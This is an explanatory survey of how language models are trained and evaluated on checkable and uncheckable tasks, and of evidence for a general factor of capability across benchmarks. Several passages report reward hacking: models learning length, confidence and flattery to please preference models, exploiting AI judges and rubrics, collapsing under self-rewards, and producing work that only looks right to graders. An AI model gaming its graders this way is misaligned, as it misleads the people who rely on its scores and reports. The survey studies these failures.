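Overall, the evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes small models more reliable and helps them solve some new problems. The evidence is weaker for frontier models, which get far more training on more varied tasks. Reliability matters a great deal in AI research, where many experiments are too expensive for an agent to try 256 times.

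### Rewards for uncheckable tasks

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so developers use substitutes. The best-established is a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which one a person would choose:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A two-point lead in score corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that raters will prefer that answer. Training reinforces anything that raises the score, including qualities that raters like but that don't make an answer better, such as length, confidence and flattery. Beyond some point, more training keeps raising the score while the answers get worse. People also can't judge work they don't understand. Song and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive and may offer little guidance where models are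 already better than people.

A language model can judge answers much more cheaply, but if it shares the misconceptions of the model it is judging, it will reward them. Models also tend to give themselves ten out of ten, which shows how lenient a judge can be. A separate judge avoids some of these problems, though a model that trains against it for long enough may find phrases that reliably earn high scores.

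Developers can make the judge's task more specific with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. For a medical question, the rubric might award points for asking about allergies, giving a safe dose and saying when to see a doctor. This works well if the list covers what matters, but a model gets no credit for an important point the list omits. A model can also learn to mention every item without giving coherent advice.

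Another approach is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the most common answer was more accurate than a single attempt on three test datasets, so it can provide a useful training signal. Training reinforces the right answer if it appears in 45 per cent of attempts and the most common wrong one in 20 per cent, but reinforces the wrong answer if those figures are reversed. The model can also get a perfect score by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that long training on rewards from a model's own outputs can lead to this kind of exploitation and a collapse in performance.

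Likelihood-based methods need a good written answer, but they don't need a program to check the model's own answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, JEPO, for tasks such as mathematical proofs, which are too long and varied to compare with an answer key. The model writes some reasoning, and its reward depends on how probable that reasoning makes the reference proof. JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It did better on data that included proofs, where RLVR could use only part of the data. However, JEPO needs a proof that someone has already written, and a model that finds a different valid proof may get a low reward. The method is therefore better suited to catching up with human knowledge than to going beyond it.

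Developers could also accept a small or unreliable supply of correct answers. Rahman and colleagues found that this can work surprisingly well, depending on the model's earlier training. With only eight mathematics problems to practise on, a Qwen model already trained on a lot of mathematics kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 30 points on a standard test. A Llama model reached its maximum reward after 55 steps but gained only 11 points, because it had largely memorised the problems.

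Wrong answer keys did more damage to models without the right background. The Llama model's test results got worse once at least half of the answers in its training data were wrong, but its training reward rose almost as fast as with correct answers. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning anything useful. Llama did learn from weak supervision after the researchers trained it on more mathematical text and then on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The worked examples were essential, as training on the final solutions alone did not help.

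## How large the gap is between checkable and uncheckable tasks

Language models should improve faster at tasks that a program can score, because all the substitutes for an automatic checker are weaker. The size of this gap is hard to measure, since a task that is difficult to score in training is usually just as difficult to score in a test.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Suppose a model passes 70 per cent of a set of coding tests, and a magazine editor accepts 20 per cent of its articles. The model may be worse at uncheckable work, or the gap may have other causes. The editor may be strict enough to reject most professionals too. An article may take a person two days and a coding task an hour. The model may not know what the magazine published last month. Developers also have far more code with tests to train on than drafts with an editor's comments.

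A fair comparison would keep the work, the model, the instructions and the number of attempts the same, and change only the scorer. Human judges would also review some professional work without knowing who produced it, to show how often they reject work by professionals. To compare rates of progress, the judges' standards would have to stay the same from year to year.

Even if a model is equally good at everything, its work could score lower with people than on a test because people want several things at once. If a piece of work has to meet five independent requirements, and the model meets each of them 80 per cent of the time, it scores 80 per cent on a test of one requirement, but a person who insists on all five accepts only 33 per cent of the work.

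Automatic scores can be too high or too low. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects with tests for each, was the standard coding benchmark for a long time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends against it because of growing contamination. Models may have seen the problems or their solutions in training, which makes scores too high. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the opposite problem, where tests written for one solution reject other valid ones.

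### The same code scored by tests and by people

The closest to a fair comparison comes from software. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' own tests, which it could not see, 38 per cent of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without more work.

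Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that fixing one of these attempts would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a whole task.

The difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain this result. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, and the model's 38 per cent is about what its record on METR's other software tasks would suggest. But programs can catch some of the faults, such as formatting errors, so part of the gap came from faults that these tests missed and other automated checks could have caught. Four passing attempts are also far too few to estimate how often such code is good enough, and METR's staff reviewed the code, rather than the people who run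 the projects.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), fixed several of these problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program.) Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 changes by human developers that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They would have merged only 68 per cent of the human changes, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness.

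On average, the models passed the tests on about 56 per cent of the problems, and the maintainers would have merged their code on about 21 per cent. Adjusting for strictness raises the merge rate to a little over 30 per cent, leaving a gap of 24 points, so roughly half of the code that passed the tests was not good enough to merge.

This is good evidence that test scores overstated how useful these models were, but weaker evidence of a limit on what they could do. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may have changed a lot since then.

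More recently, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, describes 150 coding tasks for which maintainers listed their requirements for merging a change. A solution that fails any requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks.

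One task was to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program's output was correct, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the new function sends warnings, each long warning would be split between two places.

Lu and colleagues chose the tasks to be hard, so these scores don't measure the gap. But the tasks show that some uncheckable work can be made checkable. Tests and an AI grader now apply requirements that used to exist only in the maintainers' heads. A laboratory could train a model against requirements of this kind, but preparing the tasks would take a lot of labor. Each one took its author more than 40 hours, so the whole set took more than 6,000.

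### Paid work judged against professionals

Most work has no equivalent of a software test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to measure how well AI agents do real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, music and data analysis. It contains 240 projects totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project takes a person about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI.

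The automation rate is the share of projects on which people judge an agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional produced for the same project. The original paper, *Remote Labor Index*, reported a best rate of 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put the rate for Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
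|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is very fast progress on work that no program can score. Some of it came from better agent software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported this when Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. The agents now had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

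Human judgement is the benchmark's main strength, but it is hard to tell how consistent the judges are. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4 per cent of the time. High agreement is weak evidence of consistency when nearly all projects fail, because two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would still agree 95 per cent of the time. Agreement matters more now that many projects are close calls.

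The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, adjusted it to match the human verdicts on older models' projects, and then tried it on two newer models. People had accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's projects, but the AI judge accepted 43, so at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong.

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right application to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using such applications.

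A lab that trained GPT-5.5 against this judge would therefore have mostly rewarded work that clients would reject. The judge was still useful for comparing models, since it ranked them almost as people did. But progress measured by an AI judge could be much slower than it appears, especially if newer models are better at producing work that only looks right.

### Time horizons outside coding

A time horizon would allow a more direct comparison between fields because it measures every task by how long it takes a human. But it works only if longer tasks are harder for the model, which is generally true in software.

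The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If a model succeeds at 16 per cent of both two-hour and 40-hour projects, its success rate never crosses the 50 per cent mark that defines its time horizon.

This result also suggests that project length is not what kept the scores down, since the models would otherwise have done much better on the short projects. But the best model at that point had completed only 38 projects, so a modest effect of length could have gone unnoticed.

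The lack of a checker can't be the whole explanation either. The Center gives transcribing music as an example of quick work that models couldn't do, although a program could compare a transcription with the correct score. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, even though it has no right answer. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in hearing, seeing and operating software.

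### Tests of professional judgement

Models do worse when an employer sets the standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. The result covers current models, though a pass-or-fail verdict from one employer doesn't show how close they came.

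OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra look better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on projects in consulting, finance and design. It passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. On a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly in all five attempts.

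But the spreadsheet questions have right answers, and the legal assignments come with detailed requirements. In both cases, someone has already decided what matters, which is often the hardest part of professional judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that the same model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one reviewer's impression, but we would expect this pattern from a model trained heavily to raise automatic scores.

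One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, another hands-on review, is more favourable. It tests Fable 5.2 on jobs ranging from reprogramming a small keyboard to launching a business, and concludes that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. The remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe and presumably harder to test for.

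### Whether practice on checkable tasks transfers

If practice in mathematics and coding made models better at everything, they could improve at uncheckable tasks too. Hu, Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in two ways in *Breaking Barriers* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026).

They first compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects that the reinforcement learning covered and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Models trained this way on mathematics, coding or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 points on the rest.

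Those 18 models came from developers who had used different methods and data, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. They used mathematics problems for one copy, coding problems for another, and questions from other fields of knowledge for the third. None improved significantly across the subjects it wasn't trained on. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

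The 18-model comparison is weaker evidence than its averages suggest. Eight of the models got worse even in the subjects they had practised, and the average gain in those subjects disappears without the two largest gains. If training doesn't improve the skill it targets, we can't learn much from it about whether improvement spreads. Improvement did seem to spread in one follow-up experiment, in which Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics. The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, both statistically significant.

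A more important limitation is that all these benchmarks have right answers. The study tested whether practice transfers from one checkable subject to another, so it provides little evidence about uncheckable work. Many medical and legal questions also depend on facts that a model can't learn by practicing mathematics.

Rahman and colleagues found much wider transfer in experiments with eight practice problems. A small Qwen model gained 32.3 points on a mathematics test from practising only science problems, about as much as it gained from practising mathematics. A larger Qwen model gained 21 points in mathematics from practising puzzles about graphs. Llama models gained only 7 to 9 points in mathematics from practising science or graph puzzles.

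If eight science problems improve a Qwen model's mathematics as much as eight mathematics problems do, the model probably learned little science or mathematics from them. More likely, training made it use abilities it already had from pretraining, or taught it general habits such as working step by step and finishing its answer properly. These habits might also help with uncheckable tasks, but a model can only acquire them once.

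All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which are trained on a much wider range of tasks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also improved on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. This looks like broad transfer, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which part of the training produced it, and a robot simulator can also check results automatically.

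### Whether the gap is widening

Language models have made large gains on checkable tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It scored 69.9 per cent on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, up from 56.3 per cent for the previous version. Yet its work still fell short of the professional's on 59 per cent of the freelance projects.

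Such figures can't show by themselves whether uncheckable skills are falling further behind. Suppose that the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, quadruple every year for both kinds of work, but uncheckable work is always exactly one year behind:

| Year | Checkable | Uncheckable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
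| 3 | 94% | 80% | 14 points |
| 4 | 98% | 94% | 4 points |

The delay never changed, but the gap would seem to be widening if measured over the first two years and closing if measured over the last three.

The main evidence for a widening gap, METR's study of maintainers, is very weak. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

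Comparing recent models gives a better reason to doubt that a model good at coding will be as good at everything else. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 per cent on FrontierSWE, only 4.4 points below Fable 5.2, but its rate on the Remote Labor Index was about 21 per cent, roughly half of Fable 5.2's. Gemini 4 Carbon scored lower than both in coding, at 61.2 per cent, but Hindustan Times reports that it beat both on a benchmark of business workflows.

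The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that the gap is closing. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the odds that the best agent would match the professional rose about 27-fold. In METR's sample, the odds of passing the software tests rose only about fourfold between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 15 months apart. The comparison is loose, because the periods differ and agent software for freelance work improved a lot, but agents are clearly improving at uncheckable work.

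There is also some evidence that human approval follows test scores after a delay, as METR suggested in 2025 when its agent made decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, passed the tests on 32 per cent of the problems in METR's later sample. The maintainers' adjusted merge rate averaged about the same across all five models, whose average release date was around April 2025, so the delay was roughly ten months.

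The faults also changed in the order expected if code quality improves later than test performance. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the test score hardly rose, and most of the improvement was in code quality.

The software evidence fits a delay better than a permanent barrier, but ten months may be too short for other fields. Code that passes its tests is already close to being good code, and laboratories have millions of maintainers' comments to learn from. Much uncheckable work has neither advantage. The Remote Labor Index can't be used to measure the gap in such work, because its projects have no automatic scores.

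## Whether a general factor of intelligence exists in language models

GPT-6 Astra came close to Claude Fable 5.2 on a coding benchmark but completed only about half as many freelance projects. If mismatches like this are rare, models that are better at coding will usually be better at most other tasks. A similar pattern in people has been studied for more than a century, and several research groups have applied psychologists' methods to language models.

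### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. People with strong verbal skills, for example, tend to have better memories and spatial skills than average. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between a wide range of mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, a moderate link on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs and orangutans.

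Spearman proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or g, explains these correlations. To look for it, researchers scale the scores on each test to have a variance of 1 and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person.

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. The total variance is 4, and the best sum gives every test the same weight. This component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.7 = 3.1, so it accounts for 3.1/4, or 77.5 per cent, of the total. The other three components get 7.5 per cent each. More generally, if K tests all correlate at r:

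share of first component = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

Even with four unrelated tests, the first component would explain 25 per cent of the variance, so a percentage means little unless we know the number of tests. With real data, one component will also come out larger than the rest by chance. Researchers therefore use parallel analysis, in which they shuffle each test's scores among the test-takers many times and keep only the components larger than those from the shuffled data.

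Factor analysis is a similar method that first removes the variance specific to each test, including variance due to luck. In the example, it gives a general factor that explains 70 per cent of the variance instead of 77.5. Each test's correlation with the factor, called its loading, is the square root of 0.7, or about 0.84. In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

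### Three explanations for the same correlations

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary of test scores, which hardly anyone disputes, from g as a real capacity that makes those scores correlate. Psychologists have proposed several causes for the correlation, and at least three can produce exactly the pattern in the four-test example.

The first explanation, Spearman's, is that each person has some amount of one underlying ability, which every test measures along with something specific to that test. If the ability accounts for 70 per cent of the variance in each test, every pair of tests correlates at 0.7.

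Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a random 700. Any two tests then share about 490, or 70% of the processes each test uses. No process is general, and none has to be involved in every test.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that growth in one ability helps others grow. For instance, a child who reads well learns more from mathematics books. If four abilities start out uncorrelated, and each is then raised by 21 per cent of the final level of each of the others, their final levels correlate at about 0.7.

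All three accounts predict the same table of correlations and the same first component, so factor analysis of that table cannot distinguish between them. They differ on how directly improving one ability would affect the others. To test them, researchers have to improve one ability and measure whether the others change.

### Studies that found one dominant factor

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the test-takers. They collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Their 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variance.

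A model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities below the general factor, but that model gave impossible results. The model that worked had a strong general factor, a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and allowances for three pairs of very similar tests.

The tests may account for most of why the correlations look much stronger in models than in people. Luck and tiredness make human scores noisy, which lowers their correlations. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.88 according to one test's manual and 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, compared with 0.97 for the models' tests. The models also took no spatial tests, so the fairest comparison is with verbal tests in people, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Dividing by reliability to remove the effect of noise raises the human figure to between 0.63 and 0.80, and the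 models' figure to 0.75. The models' general factor is therefore strong, but perhaps no stronger than people would show on similar tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer data, the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

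Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

### Studies that found several factors

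Others have concluded that models have several distinct abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Comprehension explained 33 per cent of the variance, predicting the next word 31 per cent, and reasoning 17 per cent. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another.

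The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Both scored more than three standard deviations above the average on it, and no other model scored much above one. With only 29 models, a factor that mostly separates two of them from the rest is weak evidence of a distinct ability. The factor model also fitted the data poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, though a second method gave similar factors.

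Their results don't rule out a general factor either. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and the three factors correlated at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. If we treat the three factors as tests, the first component accounts for about 60 per cent of their variance, compared with 33 per cent if they were uncorrelated. Psychologists often describe human abilities this way, with a general factor, g, above several broad abilities.

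Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found even more factors. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight, including everyday language understanding, reading long documents and graduate-level reasoning. The factors changed little when they left out 30 per cent of the models. Some are weak, though, such as the factor for social and ethical judgement, on which no task has a loading above 0.38.

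This method was unlikely to show a general factor, because it requires the factors to be uncorrelated. Suppose two coding tests each load 0.8 on a coding factor and 0.4 on a writing factor, and two writing tests have the reverse loadings. Although the factors are uncorrelated, tests of the same kind correlate at 0.80 and tests of different kinds at 0.64, so the first principal component accounts for 77 per cent of the variance. The same scores can therefore be correctly described as showing either two independent skills or a dominant general factor.

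The eight factors are still useful for comparing models. Maimon and colleagues show that two models with almost identical ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, have very different strengths. Two models can differ this much even if a strong general factor exists.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component in models' benchmark scores and a possible second one. The first captures about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is borderline statistically significant. Models score high on it if they are good at computer use and office tasks but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest, which included GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The second component therefore seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to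 work on.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this general factor to practical use. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because old ones become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on the method, solves this by giving each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

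expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above that level should score 88 per cent, and a model 10 points below it should score 12 per cent. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near zero to near 100 per cent over a narrower range of capability.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one. A third model, tested on both, scores 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.2, the third model is 10 points above the old model and 10 points below the new one, so the new model is 20 points above the old one.

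Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when results for other models are added. The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The capability estimates rise roughly in a straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute.

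The formula assumes that one number is enough to predict a model's scores on every benchmark, and it would produce an index even if that were false. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on a coding benchmark and 20 per cent on a writing benchmark, and another does the opposite. If the two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the formula gives both models the same capability and predicts that each will score 50 per cent on both benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

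Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for particular fields. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

The ECI, a single number, predicts most benchmark scores well. Its median correlation with an individual benchmark is 0.90, and the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark's scores help determine the ECI.

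It is less clear how well the index covers work without a right answer. Every benchmark in it must give a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out rankings based on people's votes between two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, found that two of its results kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with Arena ratings or with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. This shows that the scales broadly agree, but not that they would agree about two leading models a few points apart.

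### Why a group of models is not like a group of people

Studies of g in people normally compare people of similar ages or adjust for age. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Studies of language models often pool systems released years apart, which can create a general factor out of unrelated skills.

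Suppose coding and writing skills are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Each year they release four models. One is 5 points above that year's average in both skills, one is 5 points below in both, and the other two are above average in one skill and below in the other.

| Models included | Average coding score | Average writing score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
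| Year 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| All three years | 40 | 40 | 0.73 |

Within any year, a model's coding score does not predict its writing score, but across all three years the correlation between them is 0.73, as high as in the real data. Over five years it would reach 0.89, because the differences between years keep growing while the differences within a year stay the same.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations it finds between benchmarks depend partly on the range of models compared. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a newer benchmark, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

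Differences in model size can also produce a general factor. If larger models are better at coding and writing for separate reasons, a sample that mixes large and small models will still show a strong general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights in a model correlated with its general factor score at 0.54.

Many models are also related to one another. Many of those on Hugging Face are modified versions of the same few base models, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same internet text. A hundred variants of one strong model and a hundred of one weak model would produce very high correlations between tests, but would provide little more information than two models. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so close copies probably don't explain their general factor. But their strictest filter compared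 only names and numbers of weights, so two versions of the same base model with very different names could both stay in the sample.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) raises the further problem that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests. This selection could make the correlations either stronger or weaker.

Finally, developers know which benchmarks matter and try to raise all of them. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own data and engineering, and developers pay for it all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence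 for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. The spending isn't decisive, because specialised training might also improve other skills.

### What remains after removing date or size

Krakauer collected results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

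To remove the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. Release date explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in each benchmark. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variation, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. General improvement over time therefore can't be the whole explanation for the correlations. If it were, the correction would have reduced them to zero, as it would in the coding and writing example.

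However, removing the trend over time does not remove differences in size and cost between models released together. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, together with Claude 3 Opus, its largest at the time.

Kearns controlled for model size. The data cover 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and keeping track of objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between question sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score that each model's size would predict.

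| What the analysis removes | Average correlation before | After | First component before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (Krakauer, 5 benchmarks) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 90% | 77% |
| Model size (Kearns, 19 question sets) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 62% | 49% |

The percentages in the bottom row come from Kearns's largest eigenvalue, which fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a possible 19. If the 19 question sets were unrelated, the first component would account for only about 5 per cent of the variance, so 49 per cent is still a strong general component, about as strong as the one in people.

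Kearns concludes instead that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. This conclusion rests on a new "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn determine its scores. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. In the structured model, no single factor dominated, and the three largest had 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

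But the dominant factor disappeared even when Kearns did not account for size. The structured model also converts the scores to a scale that stretches out differences near the level of random guessing and near 100 per cent. With this conversion alone, the three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost exactly the same as in the structured model. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor. Because the factors in the structured model can correlate with one another, there could still be a general factor above them, as in Burnell and colleagues' data.

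The structured model has some advantages. It explains the order in which abilities appear as models get larger, with simple counting and parsing first and tasks with many steps last. It also predicted scores on question sets left out of the analysis slightly better than a rival method, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Whether it is right to control for size depends on why larger models score better. If they do better at everything because they have more of one shared ability, then size causes the general factor, and subtracting its effect removes part of what we are trying to measure, so the corrected figure is too low. If size helps with each skill separately, subtracting its effect is right, and the uncorrected figure is too high. We can't tell from the scores which of these is true. Neither study controls for both date and size, and neither accounts for how much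 developers spend on data for each skill.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer suggests this happened because laboratories had all been building larger models and training them on more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning, tool use and code.

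This explanation is plausible, but seven models per period are very few, and the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, closer to the top of the scale. As scores approach 100 per cent, the differences due to ability shrink and random variation matters more. Suppose one ability spreads models' scores with a standard deviation of 10 points on every benchmark, and chance adds a standard deviation of 4. Each pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.86, and with five benchmarks the first component explains 89 per cent of the variance. If a ceiling halves the spread due to ability to 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.61 and the first component's share to 69 per cent, although the models are no more specialised than before.

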